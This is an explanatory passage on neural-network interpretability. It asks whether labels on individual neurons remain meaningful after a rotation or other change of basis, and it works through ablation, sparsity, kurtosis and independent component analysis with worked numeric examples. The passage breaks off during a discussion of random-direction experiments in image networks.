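# Whether neuron-level explanations of a neural network survive a change of basis

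## Neurons, activation vectors and bases

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. Each number that a middle layer produces is the value of one neuron, and a large model has hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what each neuron computes) until the outputs are good. Any roles the neurons have emerge from training rather than from a designer's choice, and interpretability research tries to work out what those roles are.

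The oldest approach studies neurons one at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, trace it to work from the 2010s that found neurons closely aligned with recognizable concepts. Confidence in the approach later fell. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons: single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons. Both works argue for going back to neurons.

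We can re-express the values in a layer in different coordinates and adjust the next layer to match. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but no single number means what it meant before. This mathematical equivalence also raises the question of whether a neuron's meaning was ever a fact about the network.

### A two-layer network and its coordinates

The smallest network in which the question arises has two layers of weights:

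output = W₂ σ(W₁x)

Here x is the input, written as a list of numbers. The matrix W₁ turns x into a new list whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of x. The nonlinearity σ is a function that then acts on each entry of the new list separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally, W₂ forms weighted sums of the results. Many networks also add constants called biases, which don't affect the argument.

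A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of the hidden layer, σ(W₁x). Its value depends on one row of W₁. Feucht and Bau's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), give an example with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first row of the matrix is (0.34, −0.02, 1.01), so the first neuron's weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive. The other two rows give 1.574, which is also unchanged, and −3.018, which ReLU turns into 0. The activation vector, the list of all the layer's neuron values for this input, is therefore about (0.67, 1.57, 0).

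An activation vector is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For a layer with two neurons, this space is a plane, with the first neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the second neuron's value on the vertical axis. Suppose the first neuron has a high value when an image contains a lamp, and the second when it contains a wheel. A picture of a lamp might give the point (3, 0), and a picture of a wheel (0, 2). These two axes form the neuron basis. A basis is any set of axes that gives every point exactly one set of coordinates, and there is no purely geometric reason to prefer the neuron basis to another.

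A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single quantity. On a plot with neuron 1 on one axis and neuron 2 on the other, "neuron 1 plus neuron 2" is a diagonal direction. Each neuron is also a direction, along its own axis.

If we turn both axes clockwise by 45 degrees and leave the points where they are, the lamp picture's coordinates become about (2.1, 2.1) and the wheel picture's about (−1.4, 1.4). Each coordinate now responds to both lamps and wheels, so neither fits the label "lamp" or "wheel". The information is still there, though. Adding the two new coordinates and dividing by √2 gives back 3 for the lamp picture and 0 for the wheel picture.

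Re-expressing points in new coordinates like this is a change of basis, which multiplies every activation vector by an invertible matrix. A rotation turns the axes using an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. (Strictly, orthogonal matrices also include reflections.) Other invertible matrices stretch and shear the space. For example, if the new coordinates are "twice neuron 1 plus neuron 2" and "neuron 1 plus neuron 2", the lamp picture moves to (6, 3) and the wheel picture to (2, 2). The angle between them shrinks from 90 degrees to about 18, but the inverse matrix still recovers the old values exactly. A change of basis is dense when every new coordinate mixes all or nearly all of the old ones, as both of these changes do.

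### What neuron-level explanations look like

A neuron-level explanation assigns a meaning or role to an individual neuron. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) opens with the example of unit 13, which detects table lamps in a network that classifies photographs of places. "Detects" here means that the unit's value is high on the parts of an image that show a table lamp. In a convolutional network like this one, a unit is a filter that slides across the image and produces a map of values, one for each position. The map shows researchers where in the image the unit responds.

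Bau and colleagues automated this kind of labeling. They assembled a large set of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colors, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the threshold that its values exceed at only 0.5% of positions, and kept the regions above it. They then compared those regions with the regions that carry each label, dividing the area of overlap by the total area that the two cover. If a unit's highest score was above 0.04, they counted it as a detector and gave it the label with that score. This cutoff is low, and some units exceed it for several concepts. Raters still found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by humans, among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network.

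A label only indicates that a unit matches a concept. To find out whether the network relies on the unit, researchers use ablation, which means setting the unit's value to zero, or to its average, and seeing what changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They looked for the units whose removal most reduced recognition of ski resorts, and found that the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the layer's 512 units cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene types barely changed. When the researchers instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was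 still 77.7%.

Neurons can also serve as the parts of a circuit, a small piece of the network's computation that accounts for one behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and ablating them almost completely removed it.

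### Two senses of "sparse"

Much of the case for neurons rests on findings of sparsity, a word with two meanings that are easy to run together.

Activation sparsity means that only a few coordinates of an activation vector are far from zero on any one input. Tigges and colleagues tested a version of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. The share of neurons that must be kept varies a good deal between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from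 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

Explanation sparsity concerns how many coordinates are needed to account for a concept or behavior. In the ski-resort example, 20 of 512 units accounted for most of the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. Researchers can also measure sparsity by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on only a handful of neurons and testing how well it detects a concept such as German text. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used such probes on language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

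Neither explanation sparsity nor activation sparsity guarantees the other. For example, suppose each of a layer's 100 neurons tracks a different property of an image, such as its brightness, its contrast or the height of the horizon. The layer has explanation sparsity, because explaining how it represents brightness takes only one neuron. But it lacks activation sparsity. Every photograph has some brightness and some contrast, so nearly all 100 values are far from zero all the time.

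In the reverse case, each photograph might switch on its own random set of ten neurons in a layer of 10,000. Every activation vector would be extremely sparse. But if thousands of the photographs show dogs, nearly every neuron in the layer would be involved in representing "dog", and almost all of them would also fire for photographs with no dog. Showing that a model can do without most of its neurons on any given token therefore doesn't establish that the remaining ones are readable. Tigges and colleagues support the claim of readability with separate tests, such as whether a written description of a neuron predicts when it will fire.

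### Neurons in a transformer

Most of the recent debate concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it in a series of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP is a two-layer network like the one above. It reads from the residual stream through one matrix, applies a nonlinearity in a hidden layer typically about four times as wide as the stream, and adds the result back through a second matrix. The coordinates of this hidden layer are the transformer's neurons. The coordinates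 of the residual stream do not count as neurons in this sense, because every layer reads and writes them through matrices that can mix them freely.

In current language models, these neurons usually have a gate. The most widely adopted design is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) lists as a component of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron computes two different weighted sums of its input, known as "gate" and "up", and combines them:

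neuron value = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The neuron's value is SiLU of the gate multiplied by "up", which can have either sign. If the gate is 4, the neuron's value is about 11.8 when "up" is 3 and about −11.8 when "up" is −3. If the gate is −4, the value is within about 0.2 of zero in both cases.

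The neuron then multiplies its value by a fixed output vector, one column of the second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. They also note that SiLU dips slightly below zero when the gate is weakly negative, which reverses the sign of the contribution.

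A transformer neuron can therefore have one label for what makes it fire and another for what it writes, and the two may give different impressions. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs when judged by its inputs, but it has only one when judged by its output. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

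### Same behavior, different units

The mathematical worry can now be stated exactly. Write h for the activation vector σ(W₁x), so that the two-layer network's output is W₂h. Choose any invertible matrix M, multiply h by it to get a new hidden vector r = Mh, and replace W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The output becomes

W₂M⁻¹r = W₂M⁻¹Mh = W₂h

which is the same as before for every possible input. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to a layer of an image network in 2017, far fewer of the new coordinates matched a concept, although the layer supported exactly the same classifications.

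The equivalence also holds on a real computer, despite rounding errors. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated the residual stream of a small language model by multiplying a random rotation into every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. They had first simplified the model's normalization step so that it worked identically in any rotated basis. The rotation changed the loss, which had been about 3.02, by less than training the same model from a different random starting point does.

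Two networks can give identical outputs on every input even though only one has readable units. In the first, a researcher can label unit 13 a table-lamp detector and test the label by ablation. In the second, each unit responds a little to lamps and a little to many other things. Either the first network's units are readable only because of an arbitrary choice of coordinates, or they reflect something about how it computes its outputs that cannot be inferred from the outputs alone.

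There are three main views of what follows from this. One is that only the space of activation vectors matters, and the neuron axes are an arbitrary basis for it. Another is that neurons are special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which gives the layer what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis. The third is that researchers have to search for the right units, which may be directions that don't line up with any single neuron, for instance because the layer represents more concepts than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

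## What a rotation preserves and what it destroys

Proponents of all three views accept that a change of basis does not affect the network's outputs. They disagree about how much of what researchers say about a network should survive such a change, though how much does survive is a mathematical question.

### Why the outputs stay the same

Let h = σ(W₁x) again be the activation vector. If the transformed network forms r = Qh for an invertible matrix Q, and the next layer uses the weights W₂Q⁻¹ instead of W₂, then Q⁻¹ and Q cancel and the output is still W₂h. This cancellation doesn't depend on the input, the trained weights or the choice of nonlinearity, so it holds even for inputs unlike the training data. If Q is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose Qᵀ.

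Q has to act after the nonlinearity. A random rotation before it would change which values ReLU sets to zero, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) notes that no matrix folded into the next layer can then restore the output for all inputs. The inverse of Q also has to be folded into every weight matrix that takes h as input. A transformer's MLP has only one such matrix, usually called the down-projection. Matrices in every block read from the residual stream, so rotating the stream means changing every block.

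Engineers use this equivalence when they quantize language models, which means storing each number with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Four bits allow only about 15 values. A single large entry in an activation vector forces those values far apart, and most of the other entries then round to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by multiplying the neuron values by a rotation that evens them out and folding the inverse into the down-projection. The nonlinearity prevents the rotation itself from being folded into the weights before it, so the model applies it as an extra step each time it runs.

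*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 random rotations on the language model LLaMA-2 7B. All of them give the same outputs at full precision, but after four-bit quantization, the best rotation beat the worst by 13 percentage points on a set of reasoning tests. A rotation that doesn't change the exact network's outputs can still have a large effect on any procedure that treats coordinates one at a time, such as rounding, or labeling or ablating individual units.

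### An example with four neurons

A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix whose entries are +1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. Dividing it by the square root of its width makes it orthogonal. For width 4, this means dividing by 2, and one such matrix Q has the rows (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

Suppose the first of four neurons detects lamps, and a picture of a lamp gives h = (2, 0, 0, 0). One output of the next layer copies that neuron using the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so it equals 2. Multiplying h by Q gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and multiplying the weights by Q⁻¹ gives (½, ½, ½, ½). The output is still ½ + ½ + ½ + ½ = 2.

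| | Neuron basis | Rotated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Weights of the next layer | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the activation vector | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 16 | 4 |

Every rotation preserves a vector's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, but a rotation can change the sum of their absolute values. Among vectors of the same length, that sum is smallest when only one coordinate is nonzero and largest when all the coordinates have the same absolute value. With n coordinates, the largest sum is √n times the smallest, so the doubling here is the most that any rotation of four neurons could produce. The sum of fourth powers is largest in the first case and smallest in the second, because the fourth power gives large coordinates more weight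 than squaring does.

Suppose the second neuron detects wheels, and a picture of a wheel gives (0, 2, 0, 0). The rotated vector is (1, −1, 1, −1), and the lamp output is correctly ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ = 0. But the first and third rotated units each have the value 1 for both pictures. No single rotated unit responds to lamps alone, and the information is instead in the pattern of signs across all four.

A rotation can also make a vector sparser. This Q is its own inverse, so it also turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Whether a rotation reduces sparsity depends on how the activations lay relative to the old axes.

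### A layer of 4,096 neurons

We can model a wide layer of sparse neurons as 4,096 independent neurons, each active on 1% of inputs. An active neuron's value follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an inactive neuron's value is 0. This distribution reasonably matches gated neurons in language models, though the independence is a simplification. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neuron values in Gemma 3 4B peak sharply at zero and have heavy tails on both sides.

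On an average input, about 41 of the 4,096 neurons are active. After a uniformly random rotation, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all 4,096 old values. With probability 1, none of the weights is zero, so all 4,096 new coordinates are nonzero if even one neuron is active.

Other measures confirm the change, which a count of nonzero values could exaggerate because many of the new values are small. The squared length of the vector averages about 41 before and after the rotation, but it is spread over about 41 values with a typical size of 1 before and 4,096 values with a typical size of 0.1 after. The average sum of absolute values rises from about 33 to about 330. Roughly 18 neurons account for 90% of the squared length before the rotation, while roughly 1,800 coordinates are needed after it. Each neuron's contribution also becomes hard to see. Elhage and colleagues point out that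 a feature in a random direction puts only about 1/√n of its size on each coordinate. Here √n is 64, so a neuron with the value 2 adds or subtracts about 0.03 at each coordinate.

### Kurtosis and the central limit theorem

Kurtosis measures the change more exactly. It is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its variance. Some authors subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

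If a neuron is active with probability p and its active values follow a standard Gaussian, its average square is p and its average fourth power is 3p, because the active values have an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3. The kurtosis is therefore 3p/p² = 3/p, which is 300 when p is 1%. It is this high because a typical active value is ten times the neuron's standard deviation of 0.1.

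The kurtosis of a rotated coordinate follows from the entries of Q. Rescale the neurons so that each has a variance of 1, which leaves their kurtosis K unchanged. A rotated coordinate is

y = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + … + qₙhₙ

where the q's are one row of Q. Their squares add up to 1, so y also has a variance of 1, and its kurtosis is simply the average of y⁴. Multiplying out y⁴ gives a long sum of products. Because the neurons are independent and have mean zero, any product that contains some neuron an odd number of times averages to zero. Two groups of terms remain:

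- The fourth power of each neuron's contribution, qⱼ⁴hⱼ⁴, which averages K qⱼ⁴.
- For each pair of neurons, the term 6qⱼ²qₖ²hⱼ²hₖ², which averages 6qⱼ²qₖ².

Write S for the sum of the fourth powers of the q's. Because the squares add up to 1, the pair terms add up to 3(1 − S). The total is

kurtosis of y = KS + 3(1 − S) = 3 + (K − 3)S

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves a more general version in which each variable has its own kurtosis.

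S measures how unevenly the new coordinate weights the old neurons. It equals 1 if the coordinate is just one of the old neurons, which leaves the kurtosis at 300. Its minimum is 1/n, when all the weights are the same size, as in a Hadamard matrix. With 4,096 neurons, that would lower the kurtosis to 3 + 297/4,096, or about 3.07. A random rotation gives an S close to this minimum. *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2019) gives the average fourth power of an entry in a random rotation as 3/(n(n + 2)). Adding up n of these gives S = 3/(n + 2), which is about 0.00073 for 4,096 neurons, so the kurtosis of a rotated coordinate is about 3 + 297 × 0.00073, or 3.2.

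By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, is close to Gaussian even if the contributions themselves are not. Each rotated coordinate is such a sum. How close it is to Gaussian depends more on the number of active neurons than on the width of the layer, because inactive neurons contribute nothing. In this model, the excess kurtosis after a random rotation is roughly 9 divided by the average number of active neurons, or 9/41 = 0.22 here. A layer of 200 neurons with the same 1% activity would have only two active at a time, and its rotated coordinates would still have an excess kurtosis above 4.

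Real neurons are not independent, so the formula is only a guide to what rotation does to them, but measurements on language models show the same drop. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the crest factor of the inputs to each weight matrix, including the neuron values that enter the down-projection. The crest factor measures how spiky a vector is by dividing its largest value by the root mean square of all its values. It ranged from 7 to 47 without rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full Hadamard rotation, which also made the values look Gaussian. Kurtosis also falls in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2 7B, the kurtosis of the activations that layers read from the stream exceeds 200 in many layers, and that a random rotation brings it to about 3 in all of them. Elhage and colleagues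 also found values of almost exactly 3 after a rotation, although they computed kurtosis across the coordinates of one token's vector rather than across inputs.

The rotation has to be dense to have its full effect. Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons per layer, a width that the standard code for Hadamard matrices doesn't support. One workaround is to rotate 19 blocks of 512 neurons separately. Each new coordinate then mixes 512 old ones instead of 9,728, which makes S 19 times as large, and an unusually large value is spread only within its own block. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that this left a crest factor of 7.0, nearly twice that of a fully rotated input. At full precision, both versions compute the same function. After four-bit quantization, the full-width rotation roughly halved the model's accuracy loss on a trivia test, from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

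### Which claims survive

The table below shows how three kinds of change affect five claims of the sort researchers make about networks. The mildest change reorders the neurons and multiplies each one by a positive number. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists both operations among those that leave a network's function intact. The other two columns assume a dense transform.

| Claim | (a) Permutation and positive rescaling | (b) Rotation | (c) Any invertible map |
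|---|---|---|---|
| "This concept is linearly decodable" | True | True | True |
| "These two concepts are at right angles" | True after reordering; unequal rescaling can break it | True | Generally false |
| "Unit 13 detects lamps" | True, though the unit may have a new number | Generally false; a direction detects lamps | Generally false; a direction detects lamps |
| "100 units suffice" | True | Generally false; 100 directions suffice | Generally false; 100 directions suffice |
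| "Zeroing this unit changes the answer" | True | True of removing a direction | True of an oblique projection |

**Decodability.** A concept is linearly decodable if some weighted sum of the neurons, w·h, indicates whether it is present. The weights wQ⁻¹ give the same sum from the transformed vector, so the change of basis doesn't affect how accurately a linear decoder can detect the concept. It can change the number of nonzero weights, though. In the four-neuron example, a decoder that used one neuron needed all four units after the rotation. The sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on a handful of neurons would therefore give different results after a rotation, while an unrestricted probe could do as well as before.

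Rotations preserve right angles. Two directions are at right angles if their dot product (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is zero. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that rotations preserve all dot products, and therefore the distances between inputs. Rescaling neurons by different amounts can change these angles. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but doubling the first neuron makes them (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. The directions for two concepts stay at right angles under rescaling if the concepts use entirely separate neurons.

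Researchers often care about right angles between directions because they want to know whether two concepts interfere. An invertible map can change those angles, but it preserves the effect of an activation change on a linear decoder if the decoder's weights are transformed to match. Suppose the activation vector moves along a direction d when a lamp appears, and a decoder with weights a detects wheels. If a·d is zero, lamps don't affect the wheel decoder. An invertible matrix M turns d into Md and a into aM⁻¹, and the product aM⁻¹Md is still a·d, so lamps still don't affect the decoder.

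Bau and colleagues labeled a unit by the image regions where its value was in its top 0.5%. Multiplying the unit by 5 multiplies the threshold by 5 too, so the regions and the label stay the same. The rescaling has to be positive because a negative factor would pick out the regions where the unit had been lowest. After a rotation, the sum of the new units weighted by column 13 of Q still detects lamps exactly as well as unit 13 did. But the thirteenth new unit is a mixture of all the old ones, with no special connection to lamps.

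Suppose that keeping 100 neurons and setting the rest to zero preserves some behavior. In the new coordinates, the same operation keeps only the part of the vector in a 100-dimensional subspace. So 100 directions are still sufficient for the behavior, although each generally involves every unit in the new basis.

If 100 neurons out of thousands are enough to reproduce a network's output, then 100 directions are still enough after a rotation, but this is a much weaker claim. A single output that is a weighted sum of the neurons, w·h, can always be reproduced from one direction, w itself, even in a network with random weights that has learned nothing. A researcher who may choose any directions can therefore get a small number easily. The neuron basis fixes the candidates in advance, so 100 neurons might not have been enough. Anyone who wants to count directions instead needs some other restriction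 on which directions are allowed.

### Ablation in new coordinates

Zeroing a neuron also has an exact counterpart in any other basis. In the neuron basis, zeroing neuron j means subtracting its value from the vector along its own axis. After a rotation, that axis becomes q, the j-th column of Q, and the operation becomes

r → r − (q·r) q

This measures how far r extends along q and removes that much. Researchers call it projecting out a direction.

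In the four-neuron example, a picture with a lamp and a wheel gives h = (2, 2, 0, 0) and r = (2, 0, 2, 0). The lamp direction is q = (½, ½, ½, ½), so q·r is 2. Subtracting 2q from r leaves (1, −1, 1, −1), which is the vector for a wheel alone.

Zeroing a rotated unit is a different intervention from zeroing a neuron. For the picture with only a lamp, setting the first entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) to zero lowers the lamp output from 2 to 1.5. In the neuron basis, this changes (2, 0, 0, 0) to (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which gives three inactive neurons nonzero values. A researcher who ablated the rotated units one at a time would find that each modestly affects the lamp output and also affects other outputs. These results would correctly describe the rotated units, but they wouldn't show that one of the original neurons carried the whole lamp signal.

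For an invertible matrix M that is not a rotation, the operation needs two different vectors:

r → r − (a·r) d

Here d is the j-th column of M, the direction in which neuron j now moves the vector, and a is the j-th row of M⁻¹, whose weights recover the neuron's value. For a rotation, d and a are the same. Otherwise they usually point in different directions, and the operation is an oblique projection, which moves r along d, rather than perpendicularly, until a·r is zero.

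Mixing up the vectors d and a gives wrong answers. Suppose neuron 1 detects lamps, neuron 2 detects wheels, and the new coordinates are "twice neuron 1 plus neuron 2" and "neuron 1 plus neuron 2". A picture with both objects might give the neuron values (3, 2), which become (8, 5). For the lamp neuron, d = (2, 1) is the change in the new coordinates when the neuron's value rises by 1, and a = (1, −1) is the vector whose dot product with the new coordinates gives the neuron's value. The dot product of a with (8, 5) is 3, which is correct, while using d instead gives 21.

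| Operation on (8, 5) | Result | Lamp neuron | Wheel neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique projection with a and d | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Perpendicular projection that removes d | (−0.4, 0.8) | −1.2 | 2 |
| Perpendicular projection that removes a | (6.5, 6.5) | 0 | 6.5 |

Only the oblique projection reproduces the original ablation. Removing d perpendicularly takes away too much of the lamp signal, and removing a perpendicularly more than triples the wheel signal. For this reason, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) separates the two roles when analyzing language models, using a "reading map" to measure how active a component is and a "writing map" for the direction along which to change it.

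### The price of translation

Any neuron-level explanation can therefore be restated in another basis and remain true. "Neuron 13" becomes a direction, a set of neurons becomes a subspace, and an ablation becomes a projection. But the restated explanation is longer. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a single index identifies a neuron, while a direction takes 4,096 numbers to specify, so an explanation that names 100 neurons becomes one that lists about 410,000 numbers.

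A researcher who knows Q can avoid most of this by writing down its roughly 17 million entries once and then referring to its columns by index. But those columns are the old neuron axes, so the explanation is short only because it uses the neuron basis again. The more interesting case is a researcher who has the rotated activations but doesn't know Q.

### Recovering the sparse basis from the data

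Independent component analysis (ICA) addresses this problem. It assumes that the observed vector r is a mixture Mh of independent variables, called sources, and estimates both the sources and the mixing matrix M from examples of r alone. In the 4,096-neuron layer, the sources are the neurons' activations.

Reordering the sources or rescaling one of them, and adjusting M to match, gives the same observations. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) restates a theorem that this is the only ambiguity, provided that at most one source is Gaussian and none is constant. Any other mixture of the sources would produce components that are not independent. The order, scale and signs of the neurons therefore cannot be recovered from the observations alone, but most of the claims in the table survive reordering and positive rescaling. With ReLU neurons, the signs can be recovered because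 the values are never negative.

Gaussian sources are an exception. If several independent Gaussian variables have the same variance, rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so no amount of data could reveal the original axes. Forré stresses that this is not a weakness of the proofs. If a layer's neurons were independent and Gaussian, their basis could not be recovered from the layer's activations, although the architecture could still distinguish the neurons.

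When neurons are sparse, searching a rotated layer for the directions of highest kurtosis leads back to the original neurons. The kurtosis along any direction of unit length is 3 + (K − 3)S, where K is the kurtosis of each neuron and S is the sum of the fourth powers of the direction's weights on the original neurons. It is highest when S = 1, which happens only along a neuron's axis. In the rotated layer, a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3.2, while the 4,096 original neuron axes have a kurtosis of 300.

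In *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019) analyze the same statistical model of sparse activity followed by an unknown rotation. They look for the rotation that maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated data's entries. They prove that, with enough examples, the best rotation is very likely to be close to one that restores the original axes, up to order and sign. The number of examples their proof requires grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons.

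Zhai and colleagues' algorithm starts from a trial rotation and applies it to the data. It cubes every value to make the large ones stand out, then correlates the cubed values with the original data. The rotation closest to the result becomes the next trial. They prove that the algorithm converges quickly once it is near a solution, and in their simulations it also succeeded from random starting points. If the matrix is invertible but isn't a rotation, a first step called whitening rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, which leaves only a rotation to find.

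High kurtosis makes the search easier, but the theorem doesn't require it. Forré gives the example of a variable that is 0 two-thirds of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its kurtosis is exactly 3, so a search based on kurtosis would find nothing. But the variable isn't Gaussian, and the theorem still applies.

ICA recovers the independent sources, which need not be neurons. Suppose a layer represents two independent, sparse concepts along the diagonals "neuron 1 plus neuron 2" and "neuron 1 minus neuron 2". ICA would return the diagonals even if it started from the original neuron values. If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, a more general theorem in Forré's notes implies that the directions can still be unique when all the sources are non-Gaussian. However, no invertible matrix can then turn the activations back into the concepts.

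Real activations also depart from the assumption of independence, so whether ICA finds anything useful in them has to be tested. Liu and Han applied it to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activation vectors per layer. On unmodified activations, only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed a strict convergence test. Scaling every vector to the same length, and accepting layers in which at least 95% of the components had converged, raised this to 10. The resulting directions were much less Gaussian than random ones, and human annotators found many of them readable, with components for word forms, phrase templates and the context of a discussion. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so the readable directions come from the distribution of the activations.

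## First view: the space of activations matters and its axes do not

A surveyor can map a field with one axis pointing north and the other east, or turn both axes by 30 degrees. Turning them gives the corners new coordinates but doesn't change the field's area or the distances between corners. "The well's first coordinate is zero" is true on one map and false on the other, so it depends on the surveyor's choice of axes. On the first view, "unit 13 detects lamps" also depends on a choice of axes, and so is not a fact about the space of activations itself.

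The way layers are connected supports this view. The next layer receives only weighted sums of the neurons. A weighted sum can measure activation along any direction, so the next layer could use the lamp direction just as well if it were a mixture of 500 neurons as if it were a single neuron. A researcher who wants to know what information a layer holds, and what the next layer can do with it, could therefore study the space of activation vectors and ignore its axes.

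### Units and patterns

In "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky compared two ways to describe the state of a PDP model, a neural network that serves as a model of the mind. One lists the activation of each unit, and the other lists how strongly each of a set of patterns across the units is present. A linear map relates the two lists. The two descriptions are equivalent in a linear network, but not in one with nonlinear units.

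An example with two units shows why. Any state of the units is a mix of two patterns, "same", which is (1, 1), and "opposite", which is (1, −1). The state (3, 1) is two parts "same" plus one part "opposite", so its pattern strengths are 2 and 1. Suppose each unit's next value is twice its own value plus the other unit's value. The state becomes (7, 5), with pattern strengths 6 and 1. In terms of patterns, the rule triples "same" and leaves "opposite" unchanged, which is simpler than the rule for the units.

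Any linear network can be described by the strengths of patterns across its units instead of by the values of the individual units. If the columns of an invertible matrix P are the patterns and s lists their strengths, the unit values are u = Ps. When the network multiplies u by W, the strengths become P⁻¹WPs. A linear network whose units were the patterns and whose weights were P⁻¹WP would follow the same rule, so nothing in the mathematics makes the original units more fundamental.

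Now suppose ReLU acts on each unit. The state (2, −4) has pattern strengths −1 and 3, and ReLU turns it into (2, 0), with strengths 1 and 1. The state (0, −2) has strengths −1 and 1, and ReLU turns it into (0, 0), with strengths 0 and 0. The strength of "same" starts at −1 in both cases but ends at 1 in the first and 0 in the second. No function that acts on each pattern separately can reproduce this, so the patterns are not the units of an equivalent ReLU network.

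In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky called the activities of individual units "subsymbols". Traditional models of the mind represent a concept with one symbol, while in the networks he had in mind, a concept typically corresponds to many subsymbols. Each unit has a meaning, but it is finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use.

A defender of the first view can also accept that the nonlinearity affects how a layer's activation vector arises, but the next layer then applies a linear map to that vector. Experiments would have to determine whether the neuron axes are more meaningful than other directions in a trained network.

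### Random directions in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the best-known experimental case for the first view. Researchers at the time often interpreted a unit by finding the images that gave it the highest values and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues searched held-out images for those with the highest hᵢ for a unit i, then did the same for random directions v, using v·h in place of hᵢ.

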